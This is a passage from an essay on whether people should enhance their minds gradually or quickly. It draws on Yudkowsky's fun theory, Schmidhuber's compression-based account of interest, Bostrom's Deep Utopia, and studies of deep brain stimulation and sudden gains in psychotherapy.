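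Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube to argue first that growing slowly might keep experience worth having, and then that it need not. A beginner who works out how to solve her first cube learns some deep ideas. One is the operator, a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest almost undisturbed. Another is parity, which explains why turning the cube can never produce certain arrangements. (As a child, Yudkowsky spent months on a cube that someone had reassembled in an impossible position.) The beginner's second cube may still be difficult, but it won't be strange in the same way. A bigger cube, or even a four-dimensional one, probably won't teach her anything as basic as parity.

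Learning is therefore enjoyable but uses up what there is to enjoy. An insight is valuable because it makes later problems easier, but there is less to learn from an easier problem. Cleverer minds get through a given supply of problems faster because they generalise sooner. *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the example of the four-dimensional cube, which a human might see as a completely new problem and an enhanced mind as one it has already solved. If the supply of problems were fixed, a mind could have more fun only by becoming stupider, as Peer could by making himself so bad at generalising that every table leg surprised him.

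The supply of interesting problems isn't fixed. A chimpanzee can happily spend its life on tasks that would bore a human in an afternoon, but it can't understand a Rubik's Cube. As a person's skills improve, some problems become too easy to be interesting, while others go from impossible to very hard. Someone who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory. Yudkowsky regards enhancement as the same process on a larger scale, driven by a better brain instead of better skills.

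### Do new problems replace the old ones fast enough?

The argument works only if each level of intelligence adds at least as many enjoyable problems as it removes. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought the step from apes to humans suggested that the range of enjoyable problems grows exponentially as intelligence grows steadily, though he admitted he couldn't prove it mathematically. His argument in *Complex Novelty* can work with much slower growth. The number of problems a mind of size *N* can represent grows like 2ᴺ. If the number of enjoyable ones grew only like *N*², doubling *N* from 10 to 20 would multiply the problems by 1,024 and the enjoyable ones by only four. He thinks even this would give anyone more than she could bear to use up before moving to the next level.

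One transition between species is weak evidence, especially when only those who gained from it can judge it. Yudkowsky also considers that deep ideas might run out. Perhaps there are only so many as deep as parity, and a mind that had learned them all would be left with trivial discoveries, such as that 845 times 109 is 92,105.

Yudkowsky's best reply comes from a problem in computer science called the busy beaver. The problem is to find the most steps that a very simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can take before it stops. For one to four states the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five it is 47,176,870, which was a conjecture when he wrote and has since been proved. No fixed method can find all the answers, so slightly larger machines seem to keep doing things that nobody could have learned from smaller ones. Yudkowsky calls this only suggestive, and says a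 person could accept it and still not want to spend eternity on the odd behaviour of machines. It supports the claim that there will always be something new to learn, but not the claim that it will be worth caring about.

### Too slow and too fast

According to *31 Laws of Fun*, people should get smarter fast enough to integrate their old experiences, but not so fast that they can't integrate their new intelligence. *Complex Novelty* argues mainly for the lower limit on pace.

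Suppose a woman lives for centuries with the brain she has now. She keeps acquiring memories and skills, and eventually has too many to hold together. Yudkowsky imagines trying to collect one copy of every lesson anyone has ever learned, and doubts that a human mind could contain them all without falling apart into unrelated associations. To make use of a longer life, she needs larger concepts that tie more of it together, so her intelligence has to keep up with her experience.

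This may not require much growth. Suppose the memories of her first hundred years fill her mind, and each later year adds as much as each earlier one. She needs 1 per cent more room in her 101st year, but by the age of 1,000 she needs only about 0.1 per cent more each year. The percentage stays constant only if a bigger mind also forms bigger memories. She could also avoid the limit by forgetting things, as people already do, although this would weaken her links with her earlier stages.

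The upper limit is harder to justify. It can't come from a duty to finish each level, because Yudkowsky suspects that she will have to move on after exploring a tiny fraction of it. He treats this as a sadness she will have to accept, and compares himself to a player who tries to kill every monster in a computer game before leaving the level.

A better reason is that a new capacity takes time to become useful. If a woman woke up with perfect pitch, she would still have to learn what to listen for. Suppose each upgrade makes her life 10 per cent better than before, but first leaves her too disoriented to enjoy anything for two years. She has her first upgrade today and continues for 120 years. The totals are in years of life at her present quality.

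| Time between upgrades | Total over 120 years |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 |
| 2½ years | 528 |
| 3 years | 487 |
| 5 years | 292 |
| 10 years | 188 |
| 20 years | 153 |
| No upgrades | 120 |

Upgrading too often ruins her life, because she never gets used to one mind before she receives the next. But the best interval in the table is only six months longer than the worst. She therefore has a strong reason to upgrade almost as often as she can bear, and a small misjudgement could ruin her life.

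The numbers are invented, but the result depends on an assumption that gradualists would have to defend, that she needs time to get used to each upgrade. If she didn't, faster would always be better. In the model, small steps don't help in themselves either. If an upgrade a tenth of the size took a tenth of the time to get used to, dividing up the change would leave her no better off.

Technology might also remove the need for time to settle into an upgrade. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) mentions Bostrom's suggestion that AI could edit new knowledge and skills directly into people's brains, so that nobody would need to study. An upgrade might then come with the habits for using it already in place. In that case, the only reason left to go slowly would be wanting to do some of the learning oneself. *31 Laws of Fun* supports this reason, warning that telling people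 truths they haven't yet worked out doesn't always help them.

### Measuring interest

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber offers a way to make this more precise. On his account, something interests a learner to the extent that she is getting better at predicting it, or at compressing it, which means describing it in fewer bits. If she needs *C*(*t*) bits to describe what she has seen by time *t*, allowing for what she knows at that time, then learning something that lowers the figure is interesting:

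interest at time *t* = *C*(*t* − 1) − *C*(*t*)

Here the two descriptions must cover the same observations. She finds random noise dull because she never gets better at describing it, and the alphabet dull because she already knows it too well to improve.

Suppose she has 100 puzzles, and writing out each solution separately takes 1,000 bits, or 100,000 in total. A single principle behind them all takes 5,000 bits to state, and each solution then takes only 200 more, so the total falls to 25,000. If she works this out over a hundred days, she saves 75,000 bits, or 750 a day on average.

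Now suppose an overnight upgrade makes the principle obvious to her before she starts. She can describe all the solutions in 25,000 bits from the first morning, so the puzzles bore her and she loses the 75,000 bits of interest they would have held. But the upgrade also lets her find patterns in a second set of problems that used to look like noise. These are ten times as long, and she could save 750,000 bits by working on them. If she has another upgrade the next night, though, the second set may become obvious too. A person who upgraded every night would have more interesting problems available each morning but would never get to work on them.

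The formula is less friendly to gradualism than this makes it seem. When she adds up her interest over many days, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is just the first description length minus the last:

[*C*(0) − *C*(1)] + [*C*(1) − *C*(2)] + … + [*C*(*n* − 1) − *C*(*n*)] = *C*(0) − *C*(*n*)

Learning the principle saves 75,000 bits whether she does it in a hundred stages or all at once, so going slowly spreads the interest out without adding any. Going slowly would increase her enjoyment if there were a limit to how much progress she could enjoy at once. If she could enjoy only 1,000 bits' worth a day, learning the principle all at once would give her one day of pleasure, while learning it steadily could give her 75. But it matters most that she is awake to enjoy the discovery when she makes it. She could work on her puzzles for fifty years and then make an enormous jump without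 losing any of the interest they held for her.

She would also need to know when she had little left to learn at a level. Herrmann and Schmidhuber, in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask how a learner could recognise in advance which tasks will lead to further progress. Past progress can in principle be a guide, but its reliability depends heavily on what there is to learn. If her work has gone stale, she may have exhausted her subject, or she may be close to an idea that would let her make progress again.

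### Tea and strawberries

Both accounts make interest depend on learning, but many pleasures don't seem to require learning. Yudkowsky partly allows for this in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he says that people needn't get bored with breathing or thinking. Breathing is too simple to vary and supports everything else they do. Thinking stays the same only in the most general sense, since they can think about endlessly many things. He looks for novelty between these two levels, in things like games, books and problems, and values a steady trickle of it for its own sake.

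Greater self-knowledge could make experience less worth having. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game because each one looks different. Then it becomes able to watch its own program, and sees the same few routines running over and over. A mind clever enough to understand itself completely might find everything boring for the same reason. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, and thinks a mind that could edit itself might reasonably decide not to be bored by its own workings.

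A commenter asks whether this describes human boredom or only Yudkowsky's. Plenty of people are content to keep winning the same way year after year, and want a new car for the status, not for what it could teach them. Another contrasts players who enjoy the same racing game thousands of times with players who always need the latest adventure. Someone else points out that interest recovers, so strawberries eaten every six months may stay delicious indefinitely. Another reader replies that most people's lives change more from year to year than it seems, and that a truly repetitive life would be unbearable. This seems right about the extreme case, but a woman who is happy with strawberries and bowling has less reason to fear exhausting what her present level offers, and so less reason to leave it, quickly or slowly.

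Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes such pleasures seriously. It asks whether life would still be interesting if technology had solved every practical problem. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, Bostrom accepts that a person might exhaust Shakespeare after a few decades, but says that her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she had a century before. He also doubts that a life without further growth would have to be monotonous. It could resemble a living kaleidoscope, in which fixed rules produce patterns that never stop changing.

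If so, a person could stop at some level and remain there happily, which weakens the case for a lower limit on pace. Bostrom does expect interest in the stricter sense, the kind that depends on important discoveries, to decline. He thinks it will probably peak around the time people build superintelligent machines, and may stay very high for a decade or so, depending on how steep the change is. It would then fall far below even the dullest periods in history, because the most important discoveries would already have been made. This decline would happen in the world as a whole, so a person could not avoid it by growing slowly.

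Bostrom doesn't treat slowness as the way to keep life interesting, either. He even gives a possible reason to go fast, remarking that anyone who hoped to be the best possible performer of some task once technology had matured would probably have to start transforming early and go nearly as fast as possible.

Bostrom compares two ways of measuring a person's progress. In percentage terms, a one-year-old with a toy xylophone is learning far faster than a student listening to a philosophy lecture, but he hopes the student finds some compensation in the greater sophistication of what she now understands. If the percentage is what matters, every life is most interesting in infancy, and an enhanced person will find it harder and harder to sustain the same rate of growth.

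### Ten per cent better every year

Yudkowsky has worked out, half in jest, how long someone's greatest pleasure could go on improving by 10 per cent a year. He supposes that its strength depends on the mass of certain chemicals released in the brain, and that the only limit is the point at which they would collapse into a black hole. This leaves room for the pleasure to become about 10⁴⁷ times stronger. If *R* is the factor by which it can grow and *g* is the annual rate of improvement, the number of years available is

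*t* = ln *R* / ln(1 + *g*)

| Improvement each year | Years until the pleasure is 10⁴⁷ times stronger |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,135 |
| 1% | about 10,900 |
| 0.1% | about 108,000 |

Slowing the improvement tenfold makes it last nearly ten times longer, but it still ends. Raising the limit on pleasure helps even less. If pleasure could grow by a factor of 10⁹⁴ instead of 10⁴⁷, the time would only double.

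Growing more slowly also doesn't increase the number of improvements she can feel. According to Weber's law, a rule from the psychology of perception, people notice a change in a stimulus only if it is large enough in proportion to the original stimulus. If she can't detect an improvement of less than 10 per cent, the whole range contains about 1,135 noticeable improvements, however fast she grows. At 10 per cent a year she feels one every year, and at 1 per cent she feels one about every nine and a half years.

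The same calculation applies to anything that has to grow by a constant percentage. Yudkowsky considers a person whose quality of life depends on the cube of her brain's size, and who insists on a 2 per cent improvement each year. Her brain would have to grow tenfold every 350 years. Since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, he calculates that she would run out in around 28,000 years. But a human brain already contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, so she would run out in about 19,000.

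She could ask for a fixed amount of improvement instead of a fixed percentage. If she added a tenth of her original pleasure each year, she could continue for about 10⁴⁸ years. But after a century her pleasure would be eleven times its original level, and the next addition would increase it by less than 1 per cent, so she would have to care about improvements too small to notice.

Or she could stop asking for her life to keep improving. A life that stays very good doesn't sound like a misfortune, although *31 Laws of Fun* holds that any particular person's life should get better and better. If people do want their lives to improve, their reasons may have little to do with rates of growth.

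### The shape of a life

In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman argues that a good life is more than one in which the good years outweigh the bad. One person might have a deprived childhood, struggle as a young adult, and be successful and content in later life. Another might have a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disasters and a miserable old age. Even if both lives contained the same total well-being, most people would think the first was better.

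This doesn't clearly favor gradual enhancement, because an overnight upgrade also makes a life rise, only more steeply. Velleman also doesn't think the upward slope makes the first life better. He compares two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by happiness. One divorces, happily marries someone else, and regards the ten years as a dead loss. The other works through the trouble with the same partner and regards those years as the foundation of what came later. Their fortunes rise and fall in the same way, but the second person's life seems to have gone better because the bad years contributed to the later happiness.

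If Velleman is right, a person should want her earlier efforts to contribute to her later success, and gradual enhancement gives them more chance to do so. The woman who discovers the principle behind her puzzles may use it to understand the next set, and the idea she finds there may help her with a third. If an upgrade gives her all three ideas at once, her months of work on the first set were unnecessary.

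A gradual process can also leave earlier efforts unused. If every small upgrade supplied ready-made knowledge, a person could keep upgrading for centuries without building on anything she had done. A sudden upgrade, on the other hand, might complete earlier efforts. A mathematician who had spent forty years failing to prove a theorem, and had helped to design the upgrade that finally let her understand it, would have good reason to see those years as leading to that understanding.

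People's sense of what makes a life go well also comes from lives of about eighty years, with a childhood, a middle and an end. It isn't clear what shape would be good for a life of ten thousand years, or for one with no expected end. Four difficult centuries might be a poor start to such a life, even if the rest went well.

### Would slowness feel like a game?

Someone who knew they could have a better mind tomorrow might find it hard to take slow progress seriously. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* expects that people will one day be able to copy insights directly from one brain to another. The commenter thinks this would be no fun because it would take no effort, and that learning the old way would be no fun either because it would no longer be a real victory. *31 Laws of Fun* makes a similar claim, that a challenge feels less real when people can bypass it, even to those who choose not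 to.

Bostrom is more optimistic. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, he says that golfers could pick up the ball and drop it into each hole. Having that option doesn't spoil the game, because using only a club is part of the goal they have set themselves. People in a solved world could create what he calls artificial purpose in the same way, by adopting goals that include limits on how to achieve them. Alexander makes a similar point about climbers, who know they could reach a summit by helicopter and still want to get there on foot.

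The comparison suits a person who wants to solve her puzzles without help, but it fits her whole mental development less well. A handicap affects golfers only during the game, not when they think about their children or their work. If she chose to stay less intelligent than she could be, the handicap would affect everything she did.

In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky proposes a more direct solution, which is that a person who finds that something seems fake because she could have avoided it could edit her emotions so that it no longer did. But Peer also edited his emotions, so that table legs would fascinate him, and Yudkowsky thinks that was no way to live. He would presumably answer that Peer's edit hid a real defect, since the work taught him nothing, while someone with a good problem to solve would only be removing a distraction. That distinction is fair, but she would need to be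 sure which she was doing. Yudkowsky thinks it may cross the line into self-delusion if someone playing a character in a simulated adventure knows that her companion in danger is a puppet, but has adjusted her feelings so that she is as desperate to save him as if he were real.

Whether slowness is artificial depends on whether the upper limit is real. If people need time to grow into a new mind, they can't reach the same experience quickly, and waiting is no more artificial than letting bread rise. If they don't need that time, going slowly is a self-imposed handicap. The objection therefore applies only to people who go more slowly than they have to, and they would have to want the slow route for its own sake, as climbers do.

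### The better years she could have had

Growing slowly also means spending longer at lower capacities. Suppose a woman will live for another thousand years and wants to increase her mental capacity a thousandfold, which takes about 695 years at 1 per cent a year. Suppose too that a year is worth 1 at her present capacity and 1 more for each doubling, so that a year at full capacity is worth 11. If she makes the change overnight, her thousand years are worth 11,000. If she makes it gradually, the 695 years of growth are worth 6 each on average and the remaining 305 are worth 11 each, for a total of about 7,500, almost a third less.

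The climb could make up for this if it were valuable in itself. Each year of it would have to be worth 5 more than in the model, which would nearly double the value of an average year on the way up. That might be true of someone's happiest years of discovery, but it would be surprising over seven centuries. The comparison would also be closer if life at the top became dull, but fun theory suggests that the higher levels are far more interesting than the lower ones. The more firmly a gradualist believes this, the harder it is for her to explain why anyone should stay longer at the lower levels.

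One answer is that each level offers experiences that a higher mind can't have. Someone who understood parity at a glance would never know what it was like to struggle to understand it. The woman might therefore want to have some human experiences before she left them behind, even if later ones would be better.

Alexander suggests in his review that a person might not have to choose between enhancing herself quickly and having the experiences of lower levels. A posthuman who missed human limits could lower her intelligence for a while, or live through a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of who she really was. If that were possible, she could jump straight to the top and visit the lower levels whenever she liked. But Yudkowsky doubts that such visits would be straightforward. A person who had forgotten her real life wouldn't know that her suffering was part of a game she had agreed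 to. If she asked for it to stop, ignoring her would be hard to justify, and she might not want her old memories back. A woman who solved her first cube before she was enhanced wouldn't need to forget anything to have that experience.

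## Do small steps let mistakes be caught in time?

A woman will enjoy what she hopes to find at a higher level only if her upgrades work as intended, and some probably won't. Gradualists hope that small steps will let her correct mistakes before the next upgrade.

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that mistakes are likely, because every part of a brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are now. His main example is Williams syndrome, which is caused by a missing section of chromosome 7. People with it are often talkative and extremely friendly, and as children they show little fear of strangers, but some never learn basic arithmetic. Following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, Yudkowsky attributes this partly to the frontal cortex being about the normal size while the back of the brain is unusually small, so that signals from the front overwhelm the rest.

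Yudkowsky thinks enlarging the frontal cortex could upset everything connected to it just as easily as it could make someone cleverer, even though the frontal cortex became relatively larger as humans evolved. Human brains have gone through thousands of generations of natural selection, but only within the range in which they varied, and even within that range a slight chemical imbalance may be enough to cause psychosis.

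Going slowly wouldn't remove this danger if every change used up some of the same limited tolerance. Five upgrades might succeed but use up that tolerance, causing the sixth to fail. Yudkowsky also warns that some kinds of madness might take time to develop, and that a person's goals might shift too little at each step for her to notice. He thinks a safe incremental path could exist, but he would sooner trust a well-designed AI to find it than people experimenting on themselves.

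Bostrom suggests checking for hidden drawbacks by asking why a change hasn't already evolved if it would be purely beneficial and could easily have arisen by mutation. For instance, a drug that improves memory by raising the level of some brain chemical might use up a limited capacity. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an online survey of ways to make people much cleverer, includes several exceptions to this rule. A brain that burned more energy would have been a burden to a hunter-gatherer but is hardly one to somebody with plenty of food. People may also be willing to have fewer children in return for more intelligence, a trade-off that natural selection would have worked against.

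### Are brains really so fragile?

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had exaggerated the danger. One cited the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who regards robustness as a fundamental property of living systems. But that reader also pointed out that a system good at resisting damage will resist deliberate changes too. Robustness might therefore make a small upgrade safe by making it ineffective, which would tempt people to try a bigger one.

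Another reader expected brains to adapt to moderate enhancement given enough time. People sometimes recover from severe brain damage by learning to use what remains, so surgeons might enlarge the frontal cortex slightly, wait a few years, and enlarge it again. Such recoveries are better evidence that a brain would adapt to the first enlargement or two than to the fiftieth, because a recovering patient relies on undamaged parts that work as they always have, and by then few such parts might be left.

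A third suggestion was to keep the parts of the brain in balance by speeding up or enlarging them all in the same proportion. Someone replied that brains learn partly by connecting events that happen a certain time apart, and the outside world would not speed up to match.

Readers also disagreed about shifting goals. One said that people's goals change throughout ordinary life too, usually without regret. Others answered that ordinary life rarely turns anyone into a sadist. Another reader gave the example of an antidepressant that had clearly improved their mood and energy but also drew them into pointless arguments. They doubted that a less introspective person would have noticed the second effect.

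### What a small step has to supply

Taking a small step helps someone catch a mistake only under four conditions:

- the effect is large enough to tell apart from ordinary variation;
- she waits long enough for it to appear;
- somebody whose judgement the change has not altered looks at the result;
- she can go back.

All four can hold. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people receiving deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, an illness of intrusive thoughts and repeated rituals (*Becoming more oneself?*, 2017). The stimulation raised one woman's libido so much that she felt as if someone else were standing next to her. She told her therapist, they found a better setting, and she reported that "now it's me again". The effect was obvious and the stimulator was adjustable. She could also judge the change herself, because it hadn't affected her idea of what she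 was normally like.

### Steps too small to notice

Suppose a woman takes a test of patience, scored out of 100, after each upgrade. Her score varies a little from day to day, so she ignores any drop of less than 4 points. She doesn't know that the full series of upgrades would lower her score by 48 points. If she stops at the first drop of 4 points or more, her total loss depends on the size of the steps and on which earlier score she compares each new one with.

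| Points lost per step | Steps in the full series | Total loss if she compares with the previous stage | Total loss if she compares with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 (she never notices) | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 (she never notices) | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 48 | 1 | 48 | 48 |

If a person enhancing herself compares each stage only with the one before, the smallest steps turn out as badly as a single jump, because each change is too small for her to notice the problem. Her safest choice is the smallest step she can detect, since larger steps do more damage before she stops.

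Comparing herself with her original self solves this problem for patience. But the comparison works only for traits she thought to measure before she began. She might watch her patience carefully while losing her sense of humour. Like the look-back tests discussed earlier, the comparison will also flag changes she wanted.

She could instead test herself more often. If the daily variation is random, averaging *k* tests divides the smallest drop she can detect by √*k*. To detect a loss of 1 point instead of 4, she needs 16 tests after every step, or 768 over the series. With 4-point steps, she would need only 12 tests in total. Smaller steps therefore require many more tests to check the same change.

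### Waiting for trouble to appear

If someone has an upgrade every year and a fault takes five years to show, she will have had at least four more upgrades by the time she notices it, and may not know which one caused it. Brennan's scheme avoids this with generation-long pauses, during which he wants scientists to monitor the effects.

Brennan proposes these pauses partly because repeated moderate enhancements might carry people past an unknown tipping point, as steady warming might do to the climate. One such tipping point would be a runaway explosion of intelligence. He thinks biological limits would probably prevent that unless people uploaded their minds, which his scheme already forbids as a radical enhancement. He can't rule out other tipping points, but considers them easier to manage than the climate's because people could pause or abandon enhancement, whereas emissions continue because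 economies depend on the activities that warm the planet.

Pauses reveal a tipping point only if something starts to go wrong before people reach it. Suppose a population can tolerate ten upgrades but not eleven. Ten pauses of thirty years would produce three centuries of good reports, and each report would make the eleventh upgrade look safer. Even if that upgrade were small, the harm from it could be enormous. Brennan wants people to be able to withdraw at any point, but withdrawing would only prevent further upgrades. It wouldn't remove the ten they already had, and by then their jobs and families might depend on those upgrades.

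Waiting can also make a change harder to undo. In *No going back?*, Pugh (2019) distinguishes temporary changes from those that someone can end at will. A cold, for example, is temporary, but nobody can end it at will. Many effects of brain stimulation can be ended at will because they fade when doctors turn off the current, but others cannot. Inserting the electrodes can damage tissue, and two patients developed epilepsy after treatment for chronic pain. Diana Ruge and colleagues found that in some patients who had received more than four and a half years of stimulation, the benefits continued after it stopped, possibly because their brains had reorganised. An earlier study had found no such persistence after six months.

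Pugh isn't troubled by this, because the lasting effect was a benefit and the patients had years to change their minds. It is more worrying for a gradualist. If a fault takes six years to appear and a brain takes five to reorganise itself around the change, the mistake will already be permanent by the time a pause reveals it.

Even a reversible change may come with another that the person wants to keep. De Haan and colleagues describe a man who no longer noticed when he was annoying people, to his partner's embarrassment. They tried other settings, but his compulsions returned immediately.

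### Who should judge?

Relatives often see changes that patients don't. De Haan and colleagues review a study in which Pham's group gave personality questionnaires to 40 people with Parkinson's disease before deep brain stimulation and three months after it began. Relatives reported that the patients had become more likely to act without thinking, while the patients rated themselves as unchanged. Lewis's group interviewed 27 patients and their caregivers. Six patients (22 per cent) thought they had changed, but ten caregivers (43.5 per cent) thought the patients had. *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes* reports that patients, caregivers and clinicians gave similar ratings before surgery. Afterwards, the caregivers' and clinicians' ratings got significantly worse, but the patients' did not.

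Relatives can be wrong too. A husband used to a timid wife may mistake her new confidence for a side effect. Still, these disagreements are a problem for any scheme that relies on the person changed by the latest step to report what has gone wrong.

A person may also notice a change and no longer mind it. One patient quoted in *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* had always insisted on perfect workmanship. When his wife pointed out that the casing he had built around their pond was sloppy, he agreed but found that he didn't care. For someone whose perfectionism was part of an illness, that may have been progress. But if an upgrade had damaged his standards by accident, he would have described it in much the same way.

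Switching off a brain stimulator can sometimes restore a patient's unaltered judgment. A 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became manic under stimulation, and medication didn't help. According to *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, doctors considered him incompetent to give consent while the device was on. With it off, he could decide for himself, and he chose to have it switched on again, accepting the mania so that he could move. His case suggests that patients whose judgment is restored this way won't necessarily reject a bad side effect, but can at least weigh it against the benefits without being under its influence.

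### Saved copies

An uploaded person could save a copy of herself before each upgrade, start it up later, and ask it to judge what she had become. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* notes that researchers could run a second copy of a simulated brain, repeat a process exactly, and compare versions that differed in one respect.

She could also test the upgrade on a copy first. If the copy ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would live through forty years in about two weeks, which would give many slow faults time to appear. But it would have to spend those years alone or with other fast minds, so faults that showed only in her dealings with ordinary people might be missed.

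The saved copy would be no wiser than the woman was when she made it, and a much cleverer successor might persuade it to agree. It also couldn't serve as a check on the uploading itself, because if uploading had changed her values, every copy she saved afterwards would share the fault. The same online survey rates the risk of value drift much higher for simulated brains than for the other methods it covers. Parts of the brain that strongly affect what people value would be especially hard to model accurately, and researchers would fill many gaps by trial and error.

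Someone whose upgrade went wrong could shut down her current version and restart a saved one. Yudkowsky describes this as being "murdered or suspended to disk" and replaced by a backup. A reader objected that if the restart came soon after the mistake, it would only be a wasted day she didn't remember.

Both descriptions seem right in different cases. The restored woman remembers nothing that happened after the copy was made, so no chain of memories or intentions leads to her from the version that is shut down. They are connected only through their shared past. If the copy is restored after a day, the two versions still have nearly everything in common. After fifty years, the later woman may have raised a child and changed her mind about most things, and restoring the copy would destroy much of what she would recognise as herself. If Parfit is right that connectedness is what matters, restoring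 a copy becomes more like killing the longer she waits.

Restoring an earlier copy is awkward because slow faults take so long to find. Going back to last week's copy would erase little of her life, but that copy may already contain the fault. A copy from fifty years ago is free of it, but restoring that one would erase fifty years. She may also refuse to go back, and shutting her down then would be much harder to defend than if she had asked for it. Leaving her running alongside the restored copy would avoid a killing, but the faulty mind would remain in the world with all its new abilities. The same difficulty applies to the test copies, since each would have lived for forty years by the time its trial ended.

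### What happened to patients who changed quickly

Nobody has radically enhanced a human mind, but medical treatment has changed some people's lives very quickly. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues (2006) followed 29 patients from before surgery for brain stimulation until 18 to 24 months after it. The patients moved much better and reported a better quality of life, and tests found no significant change in their thinking. Yet their social adjustment did not improve. Conflict arose in 17 of 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 who had been working before surgery went back to their jobs. Nineteen of the 29 felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves, as de Haan and colleagues report, and one said, "I don't feel like myself anymore."

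A gradualist could see these patients as people who had changed too fast to integrate what had happened to them. The researchers wrote of "sudden changes" and recommended preparing patients and their families. But the study had no comparison group, and Parkinson's disease and changes in medication can also affect personality. Someone who has organised a marriage around an illness may also struggle when the symptoms ease, whether or not their character has changed.

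Later research casts doubt on how common the problem is. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, searched more than 1,535 articles and found very little first-hand evidence for the changes to personality and identity that ethicists were discussing. For *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues had also interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease about how stimulation affected their sense of self. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that claims should match the evidence, but doubt that the trials Gilbert wants could establish whether stimulation directly changes personality.

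In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), patients awaiting surgery named the three characteristics they most feared losing. They and their care partners rated how strongly the patient showed each one before surgery and again six and twelve months after. Among the 49 pairs who finished, the average ratings rose. By the patients' own ratings at six months, 4 had lost a meaningful amount of at least one characteristic, and 23 had only gained. The partners' ratings were similar.

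These results are reassuring, and the method is close to what a careful gradualist would want, with a record made in advance and a second observer. It could still miss a loss the patient hadn't thought to fear. This study had no comparison group either, and some of the gains may have restored what the disease had taken. In interviews by de Haan and colleagues, 13 of 18 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder felt more like themselves after treatment, and only one felt less so.

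None of these studies compared a quick change with a slow one of the same size. They show that some people feel estranged from themselves after rapid treatment and many do not, but not whether those who felt estranged would have done better if their doctors had spread the change over several years.

### When sudden improvement goes well

Psychotherapists have studied the speed of change more directly. A sudden gain is a large, stable drop in a patient's symptoms between one session and the next, and it must also be large compared with the patient's usual ups and downs. *A meta-analysis of sudden gains in psychotherapy* (Shalom and Aderka, 2020) covered 50 studies with 6,355 participants, identified through a 2019 literature search. Sudden gains predicted better results, with an effect of 0.68 standard deviations at the end of treatment and 0.61 at follow-up. An earlier meta-analysis, *Sudden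 gains during psychological treatments of anxiety and depression*, found effects of 0.62 and 0.56 across 16 studies with 1,104 participants.

Sudden gains are also common, occurring in about 35 per cent of patients across the disorders studied, according to *Sudden gains in face-to-face and internet-based cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*. If people usually could not absorb abrupt change, these patients should have relapsed more often than they did.

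However, the comparison is biased towards sudden gains. Patients who have a sudden gain have by definition improved a lot, while the others include both people who improved steadily and people who barely improved. A fair test of gradualism would compare sudden and gradual improvers whose total improvement was the same. McGrellis's 2023 thesis, *An Exploration of Sudden Gains in Psychotherapy*, rates the quality of the studies it reviews as moderate to low. *Sudden gains and early response in routine outpatient psychotherapy* (Claus, Raulfs and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers still have little idea why some patients have sudden gains or why some later lose them.

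Many sudden gains don't last. *Sudden gains in modular CBT for mental health disorders* describes a trial with children and young people who had epilepsy. The share of patients whose gains reversed ranged from 23 per cent on one measure to 60 per cent on another, though the second figure came from only five patients. Shalom and Aderka found that sudden gains had weaker effects in studies where they reversed more often. A therapist who measures symptoms at every session will see a reversal and can respond to it.

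A sudden gain in therapy may also follow weeks of conversation about what changes, so it resembles a large step after long preparation more than an overnight upgrade. It also usually brings the patient closer to a condition that she and her therapist already recognise as health. When de Haan and colleagues asked patients how they could tell whether a change was really theirs, they most often said that they compared themselves with how they had been before they fell ill. A woman who had enhanced herself beyond the human range could not make that comparison, because she would have no earlier experience of her new condition.

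## How fast would be slow enough?

Gradualists rarely say how slowly people should enhance themselves. Bostrom's posthuman declines to give a timetable, and Yudkowsky sets an upper and a lower limit on pace but gives no number for either. Their proposals suggest five rules a person could try to follow.

| Rule | Measure | Main protection | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moderate step per generation | Generations, and each person's gain over her own baseline | Values and attachments; catching mistakes | Society, before each step |
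| No faster than people change in ordinary life | Change in personal traits per year | Staying the same person | Researchers who study ordinary change |
| Wait until the last step has been integrated | How far new abilities have become part of her life | Experiences worth having | She and the people who know her |
| Pass a test before each step | Test results | Catching mistakes | Whoever sets the test |
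| Go at the speed she chooses | Her wishes at the time | Values and attachments | She does |

### Twenty-five steps to a tenfold gain

All five rules allow small steps to compound. If each upgrade makes a woman 10 per cent more capable than she was just before it, 25 upgrades multiply her capacity by 1.1²⁵, or nearly 11. That takes just over two years at one upgrade a month, or 750 years at one per thirty-year generation.

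Steady growth can also look gentler than it is. At 2 per cent a year, her capacity doubles in 35 years and reaches about 52 times its original level after 200. Her friends would see her gain about 26 times as much capacity in the last 35 years as in the first 35.

These figures depend on calculating each gain from her capacity at the previous stage. If every upgrade instead added 10 per cent of her original capacity, 25 upgrades would make her only 3.5 times as capable, and 200 years of adding 2 per cent of the original each year would make her 5 times as capable. A limit on the percentage gained per step therefore restricts her total gain very little unless it also fixes the baseline or the number of steps.

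### Ten per cent of what?

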